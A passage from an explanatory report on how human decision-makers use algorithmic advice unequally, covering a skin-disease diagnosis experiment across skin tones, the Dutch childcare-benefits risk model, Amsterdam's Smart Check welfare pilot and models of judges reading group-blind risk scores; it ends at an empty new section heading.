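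In these recent trials, clinicians saw either equal advice about different patients or errors unrelated to race or sex. What they would do with a current model whose advice varies by race or sex has to be estimated from separate results. If clinicians have no bias of their own and follow advice equally for both groups, then

gap in decisions = gap in advice × effect of advice on decisions

Suppose a model recommends opioids for 60% of white patients and 40% of Black patients with the same pain. Doctors prescribe opioids to 55% of the patients for whom the model recommends them and 30% of the others. This effect is about as strong as that of the biased recommendations on clinicians in the hotline experiment. Doctors would then prescribe opioids to 45% of white patients and 40% of Black patients, a 5-point gap that is a quarter of the model's 20-point gap.

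By the same calculation, the biased model in the hotline experiment must have recommended calling the police roughly 40 percentage points more often for African-American men. Omar and colleagues found much smaller differences in urgent ratings, of under 2 points, which would change clinicians' decisions by less than half a point. The largest differences in mental-health referrals could still have a substantial effect.

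The calculation would be wrong if doctors trusted the advice more for one group than for the other, and the trial by Goh and colleagues was too small to rule that out. An experiment would need about 3,000 decisions, or roughly 375 clinicians judging eight cases each, to have an 80% chance of detecting even the 5-point gap in opioid prescriptions.

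## Diagnosing skin disease across skin tones

A tool that is equally accurate for two groups of patients can still widen the gap between them if doctors recognise its good advice more readily in one group. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, found that the gap between skin tones widened in this way when general physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Their experiment was much larger than the trial by Goh and colleagues, so it could detect smaller differences.

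### The photographs and the tool

The researchers recruited 1,118 physicians in 39 countries, including 389 dermatologists (the specialists) and 459 primary-care physicians (the generalists). The main analysis covers the 296 specialists and 350 generalists who recognised acne in an easy first photograph and completed at least ten images.

The study used 364 photographs of 46 diseases. Most showed one of eight main diseases, such as eczema, Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like a rash. About 32% of the photographs showed dark skin, which the researchers defined as the two darkest of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale. The scale is a crude measure of skin colour because it describes how skin reacts to sunlight, as *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* points out.

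For each photograph, doctors typed up to three diagnoses, starting with the most likely. They then saw one suggestion from the tool and could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis. Afterwards they saw the correct answer. The researchers told the doctors that the tool made mistakes, but not how many.

The tool was a neural network that the researchers trained on 31,219 images with varied skin tones. It diagnosed 47% of all the photographs correctly. For the eight main diseases, it diagnosed 58% of the photographs of dark skin and 56% of those of light skin correctly. To represent a future system, the researchers also made a stronger version by replacing a random 65% of the tool's wrong answers with correct ones. That version was 82% accurate on dark skin and 84% on light skin. Both versions were fair in the sense that their accuracy hardly depended on skin tone.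 Each doctor saw suggestions from one version, chosen at random.

### Accuracy before and after advice

The table shows how often doctors were right about the eight main diseases before and after advice from the weaker version. Groh and colleagues show these rates only in a chart, so the table's figures are estimates based on the averages and gaps they report and the share of photographs showing dark skin.

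| | Light skin, before → after | Dark skin, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, leading diagnosis | 29% → 38% | 24% → 32% | 5 → 6 points |
| Specialists, any diagnosis listed | 38% → 60% | 35% → 60% | 3 → 0 points |
| Generalists, leading diagnosis | 14% → 25% | 11% → 17% | 3 → 8 points |
| Generalists, any diagnosis listed | 18% → 50% | 14% → 41% | 4 → 9 points |

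Accuracy was low because doctors had only a single photograph, with no medical history and no list of options to choose from. The large gains in the second and fourth rows don't come mainly from the extra guess that the suggestion gave doctors. Overall accuracy was almost the same when the researchers had the suggestion replace the third diagnosis instead of counting as an extra one.

Advice helped both generalists and specialists on both skin tones. But the generalists' gap in accuracy between skin tones grew by a statistically significant 5 percentage points, both for the leading diagnosis (p = 0.008, margin of error about 4 points either way) and for the list of diagnoses (p = 0.048). The specialists' gap did not change significantly.

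### How equally good advice widened the gap

The next table shows the generalists' rates applied to 1,000 photographs of each skin tone, assuming that the tool was right equally often whether or not the doctor was already right.

| Generalists' leading diagnosis | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Right without advice | 140 | 110 |
| Wrong, but the tool was right | 482 | 516 |
| of these, corrected after advice | 106 (22%) | 56 (11%) |
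| Right after advice | 246 | 166 |

The tool gave generalists slightly more chances to correct a mistake on dark skin than on light skin, but they used those chances only about half as often. If they had accepted correct suggestions as often on dark skin as on light skin, they would have corrected 114 diagnoses on dark skin instead of 56. The gap after advice would then have been about 2 points instead of 8.

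The assumption behind the table could be wrong. For example, the tool might have been right about dark skin mostly in cases that generalists had already diagnosed correctly, which would leave them less to gain. But generalists were right about only 110 of the photographs of dark skin and the tool was right about 580, so there were at least 470 chances to correct a mistake. Even if there were only 470, generalists took no more than 12% of them. By the same reasoning, they took at least 19% of the chances on light skin.

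The table also leaves out correct diagnoses that doctors gave up because of bad advice, but there were few of these. When the tool was wrong, the accuracy of the leading diagnosis fell by only 1.2 points for both specialists and generalists. This small drop is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because generalists had few correct diagnoses to lose. When the tool and all three of a doctor's own diagnoses were wrong, generalists made the tool's suggestion their leading diagnosis 14% of the time, compared with 10% for specialists.

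### What expertise contributes

Specialists knew more to begin with, but without advice their leading diagnosis was 18 to 20 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin for eczema, Lyme disease and pityriasis rosea, a common rash. They were also less likely to order a biopsy on dark skin for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, the most dangerous of these diseases to miss.

Specialists' expertise seems to have helped them more in judging suggestions. By the calculation used for generalists, specialists accepted about 23% of the useful suggestions on light skin and 19% on dark skin. It is often easier to recognise the right answer than to think of it. Lyme disease, for example, typically causes a ring that is red or pink on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on dark skin. A specialist who did not think of Lyme disease may still remember this difference when the tool suggests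 the disease, while a generalist who expects a red ring may reject the suggestion.

Groh gives a similar explanation in Northwestern University's *Racial bias exists in photo-based medical diagnosis despite AI help* (2024), saying that generalists accept suggestions that match patterns they already know. The paper suggests, slightly differently, that generalists don't know which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. That would also explain why they accept wrong suggestions, but the gap widened mostly because generalists did not use correct ones.

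The experiment did not test either explanation directly. Generalists who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin before receiving advice. Of all generalists, 67% said they had not had enough training with non-white patients, compared with 33% of specialists. These figures suggest experience matters, but doctors who see more dark-skinned patients may also differ in other ways.

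The evidence for a difference between specialists and generalists is also mixed. For the leading diagnosis, the change in the gap differed by 4 points between the two groups, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). For the full list, it differed by 8 points, which was significant (p = 0.034). The results therefore support the idea that expertise makes the benefits of advice more equal, but they don't show that specialists avoid the problem entirely.

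In practice, a generalist can also refer a patient to a specialist. Before seeing the advice, generalists said they would refer the patient in 28% of cases, and 4.4 percentage points more often for dark skin. Some of the patients whose diagnosis they missed would therefore get another chance at a correct one, after a wait.

### Unequal benefit and biased advice

Groh told Northwestern University, "It's not the AI that is biased, it's how physicians use it." In the hotline experiment, biased recommendations led clinicians to treat African-American and Muslim men differently, which they had not done unaided. In the skin experiment, average diagnostic accuracy did not fall for any group of patients. Dark-skinned patients were diagnosed more accurately with the tool than without it, but they gained less than they could have.

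The two problems need different remedies. An audit can find a biased tool, and its makers can retrain it, but an audit of this tool's accuracy by skin tone would have found almost nothing to fix. Withdrawing the tool would reduce the generalists' gap from 8 points to 3, but it would make diagnoses worse for patients of every skin tone. A hospital would do better to train its generalists or arrange a second opinion when they reject the tool's suggestion.

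AI that improves generalists' diagnoses unequally across skin tones can still leave both groups worse off if a health service then sends fewer patients to specialists. In the experiment, unaided specialists' leading diagnosis was right for 29% of photographs with light skin and 24% with dark skin, compared with 25% and 17% for generalists using the weaker tool. Replacing those specialists with AI-assisted generalists would lower accuracy by 4 percentage points for light skin and 7 for dark skin. If a correct diagnosis anywhere on the doctor's list counts, accuracy would instead rise for both groups, by 12 points for light skin and 6 for dark skin.

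Small changes to the screen can affect how much doctors benefit from advice. Groh and colleagues randomly varied the order of the three buttons. Doctors pressed the button that made the suggestion their leading diagnosis 9 points less often when it was at the bottom. Their leading diagnoses after advice were also less accurate with this layout, by 12 points for specialists and 7 for generalists. These effects are larger than the change in the skin-tone gap, but the researchers found no sign that button order affected that gap.

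### Whether better tools close the gap

A more accurate tool might reduce the problem. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues, including Groh, tested 153 primary-care physicians on 12 photographs each, half of which showed dark skin. They trained their system to perform similarly across skin tones and chose photographs so that about 79% of its predictions were correct. Advice raised the accuracy of physicians' leading diagnoses from 11.5% to about 33%, and the accuracy gap between light and dark skin fell from 4.6 to 2.9 percentage points.

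Neither gap is statistically significant, and a fall of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, 623 lay people tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Their gap fell from 3.3 to 1.7 points. The 3.3-point gap is significant and the 1.7-point gap is not, but that doesn't show that the advice caused the fall. These results therefore give more support to the claim that accurate advice need not widen the gap much than to the claim that it narrows the gap.

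Xu and colleagues also report that in the 2024 experiment, the version that was 47% accurate widened the generalists' gap, while the 84% accurate version reduced it. They suggest that the accuracy of the advice determines its effect on equity. This is plausible, because doctors who trust a tool rely less on their own ability to judge each suggestion. When both versions made the same suggestion for a photograph, generalists changed their list in 61% of cases with the more accurate version and 54% with the less accurate one.

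A real system might not have the same effect as the stronger version. The researchers made the stronger version by correcting errors at random, so accuracy improved as much on unusual cases as on typical ones. A real system may improve first on typical cases, where doctors need less help.

Real systems may also be less evenly accurate across skin tones than the ones in these experiments. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology for Darker Skin* reports that, in a 2025 test on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, ChatGPT-4o was significantly less accurate at identifying melanoma on darker skin. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports a 10-point difference in diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin for SkinGPT-4, a language model adapted for dermatology. However, *Trustworthy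 and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that SkinGPT-R1 stayed accurate on darker skin, where other models did much worse.

How doctors respond to a tool may matter more than a 10-point difference in its accuracy. In the 2024 experiment, the balanced tool was 58% accurate on dark skin, and generalists using it corrected 56 diagnoses per 1,000. They accepted its correct suggestions less often than they did on light skin. If they had accepted them as often, they would have corrected 114 per 1,000, or 94 if the tool had been 48% accurate on dark skin.

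Making a tool work equally well across skin tones also takes more than collecting photographs of dark skin. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) reports that the large public image collections mainly show cancers on light skin, while many clinics with darker-skinned patients mostly see rashes and infections. A model may fail on a dark-skinned patient with eczema because it was not trained on eczema. In the models the study tested, the difference in diseases mattered more than skin tone.

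A model's relative accuracy on lighter and darker skin can change with its prompt. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that adding worked examples to the prompt of a small model, OpenFlamingo-3B, improved its detection of skin cancer on darker skin but worsened it on lighter skin. A hospital that tested the model with one prompt and used it with another could therefore get a different gap in accuracy from the one it measured. The model's answers also depended on blue or purple marks on the skin, which the researchers confirmed by adding such marks to images.

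There is still little research on how doctors use these tools across skin tones. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11, higher in three and similar in two. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. Only the study by Groh and colleagues tested the effect of AI advice, and none of the 16 took place where most patients have darker skin.

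Studies of newer tools often measure how they affect doctors' diagnoses without reporting separate results for each skin tone. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, for instance, reports that 37 readers listed the right diagnosis in 63.4% of cases with help from a system called PanDerm, up from 54% without it. An average like this could rise even if diagnoses improved mostly for light-skinned patients.

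Generalists already have such tools. According to *Man, Machine, or Both?*, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first AI device for detecting skin cancer in primary care in 2024, but warned that there were few data on how well it detects cancer in the three darkest skin types. Generalists made less use of good advice on dark skin in the 2024 experiment, and with this device they also have less evidence that the advice on dark skin is good.

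## Selecting welfare claimants for investigation in the Netherlands

From 2013, a model selected which parents' applications officials in the Dutch childcare-benefits office should check. The officials could not see why it had selected an application, so they had less to go on than the doctors in the skin experiment, who could compare the tool's suggestion with the photograph. The checks were part of a scandal that brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. Amsterdam was designing its own model for welfare applications at the time and tried hard to avoid the same mistakes.

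### The childcare-benefits model

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for about 583,000 households. The benefits office pays parents an advance before checking their claim and recovers any overpayment afterwards, often after a long delay. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published an investigation of the office, which was then part of the tax authority. The report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, explains how the office tried to catch mistakes earlier.

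The benefits office's "risk-classification model" compared each new or changed application with past examples of correct and incorrect ones. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider, to give each application a score from 0 to 1. Each month, officials manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. The office could hold back payment while an official asked the parent for documents and assessed them.

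One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Foreign citizenship raised the score, but never enough on its own to get an application selected. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision that fined the finance minister, the office had included this indicator because of what it found in earlier checks. This creates a risk of label bias. If officials had checked foreign parents more often, they would have found more of those parents' mistakes, and a model trained on those findings would have selected more foreign parents.

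Foreigners qualify for this benefit only if they live in the country lawfully, but the indicator gave a higher score to every foreign citizen, including those who clearly qualified. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggested a more precise indicator that would have grouped Dutch citizens with EU citizens registered in a Dutch municipality and other foreigners with a valid residence permit. The office never used one, and it dropped the citizenship indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict mistakes.

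The model could still select foreign parents through proxies. A government analysis in April 2022 found that another indicator, "age-BSN", also had a discriminatory effect. It probably worked as a proxy because people born in the Netherlands get a BSN (citizen service number) as babies and immigrants get one when they register. The people selected for checks were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch citizenship.

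### What the reviewing official knew

The tax authority told the data protection authority that officials did not know why the system had selected a case. They could not see which indicators had raised the score.

Suppose the model selects a Polish mother in Utrecht because she is not Dutch and her child's nursery is far from home. An official who knew these reasons could confirm that she is registered in the city, see that the nursery is next to her workplace, and release the payment. But if the official knows only that the model selected her, they don't know what to check. They may ask for every contract and invoice, and any gap in the paperwork can seem to confirm the suspicion. They can still approve her claim, but they can't tell that her citizenship contributed to her selection.

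This argument is based on how the office organised the check, not on a measurement of what officials decided. Giving officials the reasons for a score might not have solved the problem. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, charts that named gender made decisions less equal. Officials who learned that foreign citizenship had raised a score might similarly have treated it as evidence against the parent. Child-protection staff in Pennsylvania and Colorado could more easily disagree with a score because they also considered the allegation and the family's records.

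Because an official manually assessed each selected application, the data protection authority concluded that the European restrictions on fully automated decisions did not apply. It instead judged the model under the general rules on lawful and fair use of personal data.

### What the authority found

The authority identified three unlawful uses of nationality and judged two of them discriminatory.

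| Use of nationality | Period | Discriminatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities | January 2014 to June 2020 | No such finding |
| Citizenship indicator in the model | March 2016 to October 2018 | Yes |
| Searches for organised fraud | 2013 to February 2019 | Yes |

The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, but the records that the investigators obtained went back only to March 2016. On 25 November 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million. The minister accepted the findings and said that the office should never have used nationality in this way. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found discrimination by nationality, but not enough evidence of racial discrimination, because it could not show that the office had intended or could have foreseen a distinction by race or ethnic origin.

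### Manual selection and the strictness of the law

In the searches for organised fraud, officials chose whom to look at. When they received a tip about a childcare agency, for example, they pulled the records of the parents involved and looked for things the parents had in common, including nationality. They ran 213 such searches between May 2018 and February 2019 and asked for nationality in every one.

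In 2014, officials went further and ran two searches by nationality. The first followed a tip about false tax deductions by 120 to 150 people, which investigators had linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. Officials pulled the records of about 6,000 people with Ghanaian nationality. Their own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse, and suggested that any pattern had more to do with where people lived. A month later, after a tip about two identity numbers from an earlier fraud case, they pulled the records of 363 Bulgarians and classed 246 of them as risky.

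These searches affected people whom the model's citizenship indicator counted as Dutch. Someone with both Dutch and Ghanaian nationality, for example, still appeared on the list of Ghanaians.

The model probably selected only a minority of the parents whom the office wrongly accused of fraud. Nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years, mostly migrants or children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation from MIT Technology Review. If the model selected 100 applications a month for the roughly 80 months it was in use, it selected about 8,000 in total, and some of those must have contained real mistakes. But the model and the manual searches were not entirely separate. The government first told parliament that the group fraud investigations had not used the model, and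 later corrected this because a screening team could pass risk scores to the people running them.

The consequences of selection for parents depended mostly on the law and how the office applied it. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. Until the highest administrative court changed its position in October 2019, a parent who could not prove they had paid their full share could lose the whole benefit. For example, a parent who received €9,000 but could document only €800 of a €1,000 contribution might have to repay all €9,000. Selected parents would have faced this rule even if the model had selected Dutch and foreign parents equally.

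The National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the office had been disproportionately hard on parents. In March 2020, an advisory committee led by Piet Hein Donner criticised the strictness of the system but did not describe the office's conduct as culpable. The committee never received an internal legal memo about one of the group investigations. Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022), a paper by members of parliament, argues that the memo would have affected the committee's assessment.

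A parliamentary committee of inquiry was harsher in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). It concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed lawmakers and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month, and parliament debated the report on 19 January 2021, according to Directoraat-Generaal Toeslagen's *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021).

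The Dutch government still uses risk profiling. A State Commission that examined the practice concluded in May 2026 that it is expanding and difficult to contain, and called the government's often pragmatic approach to it untenable (University of Amsterdam, *Risk profiling by the government*, 2026).

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to select fewer welfare applicants for investigation and find more mistakes. The city's caseworkers read every application and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that Smart Check's main aim was to keep people out of debt, since they have to repay any benefits they should not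 have received.

The city was unusually open about the project. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says officials gave journalists the model and ran the journalists' tests on confidential data, returning only totals for each group. Most of the figures below come from the resulting audit, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, so small differences in these figures mean little.

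Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out sex, age and nationality, as well as obvious proxies such as postcode. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and flagged anyone with a score above 0.56.

The designers also gave staff more information than the childcare officials had. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry in the Algorithm Register, the system showed which data had led to a flag. One enforcement worker would check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate, and someone in another department would decide on the benefit. Staff received training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

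### Bias in the first version

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. A flag counted as wrong if the expert saw no need for an investigation. The table shows Lighthouse's figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| First version | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
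| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last shows that flags were more often correct for them. Both can be true because the groups had different base rates, as in the dispute over COMPAS. The table implies that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigating. These rates depend on the judgment of city staff, so some of the difference may reflect staff bias.

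The city chose to equalise the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This still leaves a gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation. With these base rates, if the city had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 26% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 34% of the non-Dutch ones.

By the city's measure, the first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

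### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias by nationality, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of whom needed investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom did. The city would give a weight of 1.25 to each of the 40 Western cases that needed investigating and the 40 non-Western cases that did not, and a weight of 0.83 to each of the rest. Each nationality group would then count as 50 cases that needed investigating and 50 that did not. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to treat, for example, a large number of past addresses as a sign that someone needs investigating merely because it is more common among immigrants.

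In tests, this almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The model also seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, so the gap between men and women remained. The first version had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap widened.

The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. Chouldechova's equation shows that the measures can't all be equal across groups when base rates differ, but a more accurate model can still reduce several gaps at once. Lighthouse therefore goes too far in arguing that reducing one kind of bias mathematically guarantees more of another when base rates differ. Reweighting, however, adds no new information about applicants, so it is more likely to trade one gap for another.

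Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that a model that is fair to migrants on average may still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases are hard to detect.

### Bias among the caseworkers

The city also measured bias in its existing process, which few agencies do before they introduce a model. The city council had already asked in 2020 how the welfare department prevented bias when it handled applications (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). Caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, which was roughly the opposite of the bias in the first version of the model.

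| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch more often | Women more often |
| Smart Check, first version | Non-Dutch more often | Men more often |
| Smart Check after reweighting, in tests | Almost equal | Men more often |
| Smart Check after reweighting, in the live pilot | Dutch more often | Women more often |

The result for nationality is hard to interpret because city staff also decided which flags were wrong. Suppose caseworkers flag 50 Dutch and 50 non-Dutch applicants, and 25 in each group have done nothing wrong. If investigators clear all 25 of the innocent Dutch applicants but only 20 of the innocent non-Dutch ones, the records will show more wrong flags for Dutch applicants. The investigators' bias against non-Dutch applicants would then make the caseworkers' flagging look biased against Dutch ones. There is no evidence that this happened in Amsterdam, but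 the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

### The live pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in the middle of 2023. The pilot ran from April to July according to the city's register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse. Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and it was about as likely as the earlier process to find applications that needed investigating. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged parents more often than people without children, a difference the city had not checked for.

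The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such cases will give scores that are too high for claimants in general. If half of the training cases and 7% of live cases needed investigating, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real risk of about 9%. The city could have corrected this by raising the cut-off.

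The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though the gap between men and women may be partly due to chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 13% of all applicants, a 22% difference would be 2.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. So the pilot was too small to show whether reweighting had reversed the bias by sex or merely failed to remove it.

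The standard for a wrong flag may also have changed between the test and the pilot. In the test, experts re-examined applications with nothing at stake. In the pilot, staff were conducting real investigations, as they had been when the city measured the caseworkers' bias. The pilot and the caseworkers' process both seemed biased against women and Dutch applicants, so some of the pattern may have come from how staff judged the applications, but nobody has tested this.

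The accounts also differ on what caseworkers did during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. According to the register, staff could still send an unflagged application to investigators, and an enforcement worker could reject a flag. The published figures don't separate the model's flags from the decisions staff made about them, so they can't show whether staff corrected any of the model's bias.

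### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

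In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate, an objection that better reweighting would not have addressed.

When the city stopped the pilot, it returned to caseworkers who, by its own measurements, were biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that going back was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why the city held the model to a higher standard than its staff, whose bias it had made no systematic attempt to correct.

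The city still had a good reason to stop, because the model led to more investigations without being better at finding mistakes. Going back to caseworkers probably spared some people a needless investigation, even if it did not make the remaining investigations fairer. To find out which process was fairer, the city could have randomly assigned applications to the model or a caseworker and hidden from investigators which one had flagged an application. It would also have needed to investigate a random sample of unflagged applications to learn what each process missed.

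Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

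## Hiding the sensitive attribute from the algorithm

Amsterdam left sex, age and nationality out of Smart Check, and American courts use bail tools that leave out race. The reasoning is that an algorithm can't treat people differently because of an attribute it isn't given. Other inputs can act as proxies for the attribute, which weakens this reasoning even when the algorithm's output is the final decision. Another problem arises when a person makes the final decision, because that person usually knows the attribute anyway. A judge who can see that a defendant is Black may adjust a score that was calculated without using race.

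Gillis and colleagues built a mathematical model of people making decisions with algorithmic advice. They found that leaving the sensitive attribute out of the prediction may not reduce the gap between groups in the final decisions, and may even increase it.

### How a judge reads a score that ignores the group

In a simple version of the model, the algorithm reports the average outcome of people with similar characteristics in past cases. Harvard CHDS's *Fairness of Machine-Assisted Decisions*, an account of a seminar by Spiess, distinguishes a group "blind" average, which mixes the groups, from a group "aware" one, which covers only people from the same group. The judge sees the defendant's characteristics and group as well as the reported average, and combines them with existing beliefs to estimate the risk. The disparity is the difference between the judge's average estimates for the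 two groups.

Suppose that 30% of defendants with a certain record would reoffend in each of two groups, A and B. The judge wrongly believes group A's risk is 15 percentage points higher, and detains anyone whose risk seems above 40%.

A blind tool reports 30%. This gives the judge no reason to drop the mistaken belief, because an average of 30% across both groups is compatible with many differences between them. If the judge takes 30% to be the risk for group B, adding 15 points for a defendant in group A gives 45%, and the judge orders detention. A more careful judge would realise that the average already includes some people from group A, and would calculate:

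estimate for A = m + (1 − w) × d

estimate for B = m − w × d

Here m is the reported average, d is the difference the judge believes in, and w is group A's share of past cases. If group A makes up 10% of past cases, the estimates are 43.5% and 28.5%, so the judge still detains the defendant from group A. If it makes up half, they are 37.5% and 22.5%, and the judge releases both. The two estimates always differ by d, which is 15 points here, so the blind tool can correct the judge's view of the average risk but not the judge's belief about the difference between the groups.

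An aware tool reports 30% for group A, which contradicts the judge's belief directly. If k is how far the judge trusts the tool, from 0 to 1, then

gap in estimates = (1 − k) × believed gap + k × gap in the data

When k is 0.8, the gap falls from 15 points to 3. A judge who expected a risk of 45% for group A and 30% for group B now estimates 33% and 30%, and releases both defendants. Hiding the group from the tool would have left the gap at 15 points.

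A blind tool can also widen the gap compared with using no tool. Suppose group A makes up 10% of past cases, and the judge expects a risk of 50% for group A and 35% for group B, which implies an average of 36.5%. The tool reports 30%. The judge learns that these expectations were too high, but not for which group. Since nine in ten past cases come from group B, most of the error probably concerns group B. A judge who was equally unsure about both figures would therefore reasonably lower the estimate for group B by about 7 points and for group A by only about 1, and the gap would grow from 15 points to 21.

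### When leaving the group out helps

The formula for the aware tool also shows that hiding the group is the better choice when the groups differ more in the data than the judge believes, because telling the judge about the group then widens the gap. Telling the judge narrows the gap only if the judge believes the difference is larger than it is in the data.

For example, suppose the recorded risk is 45% for group A and 30% for group B, but the judge expects 30% for both. If group A makes up 10% of past cases, a blind tool gives an estimate of 31.5% for everyone, and the judge releases defendants from both groups. An aware tool gives an estimate of 45% for group A. With k at 0.8, the judge then raises their own estimate for that group to 42% and detains its members.

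Whether the blind tool gives the better result here depends on why the records differ. If police arrest people in group A more readily for the same conduct, hiding group membership protects them from being scored on a false difference between the groups. If the difference is real, the blind tool understates the risk for group A, though some people would accept that error for the sake of equal treatment.

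A blind score can also narrow a gap between groups by giving people more information about the individual. Grimon and Mills suggested that this happened in Colorado, where a score that omits race seems to have made child-protection teams rely less on their beliefs about Black families. The judge in the examples above already knows the defendant's record, so a blind score adds less information.

The argument for an aware tool also assumes that the judge is mistaken about a group and wants to be accurate. A judge who is simply hostile to the group would have no reason to change. The argument further assumes that the judge already knows the defendant's group, since an aware tool would otherwise reveal it. An official who reviews anonymous files, for instance, has no belief about the applicant's race for the tool to correct.

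Finally, the judge has to know what information the tool used. A judge who wrongly thought an aware score ignored race might still add 15 points to the score. *2-Step Agent* (2026), a computational model of people who use predictions, finds that a mismatch between the tool and the user's expectations can cause harm even if the prediction is as good as possible and the user reasons perfectly.

People may also follow advice for reasons other than what they learn from it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) consider decision-makers who treat the algorithm's advice as a default and are reluctant to depart from it. Such a judge might detain a Black defendant who gets a high score from a race-aware algorithm, while privately doubting the score.

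### An experiment with maths tests

Gillis and colleagues designed an experiment in which American adults guessed how well other people had done on a six-question maths test. Participants earned more money for more accurate guesses. They saw each test-taker's gender, age and whether they had a four-year degree, along with an average score from other test-takers. For some participants this average combined men and women, and for others it included only people of the test-taker's gender. The researchers also varied whether the average was limited to people of a similar age, or of a similar age and education.

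Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that gender-specific averages would raise guesses about women relative to guesses about men. This would happen if participants underestimated women and the averages corrected that error.

The researchers planned to recruit 1,250 people. In the abstract for a June 2025 talk, Gillis and colleagues say the experiment confirmed that leaving out protected characteristics can have unintended consequences for fairness. The abstract gives no figures, including for the size of the effect. The participants guessed strangers' test scores and may have held weaker beliefs than a judge who has seen thousands of defendants.

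Green and Chen's experiments on bail partly fit the model. Their tool did not use race, participants knew this, and they went above the score more often for Black defendants. But no participants saw a score that used race, so the experiments can't show whether such a score would have helped.

### Advice that stays fair if people follow only some of it

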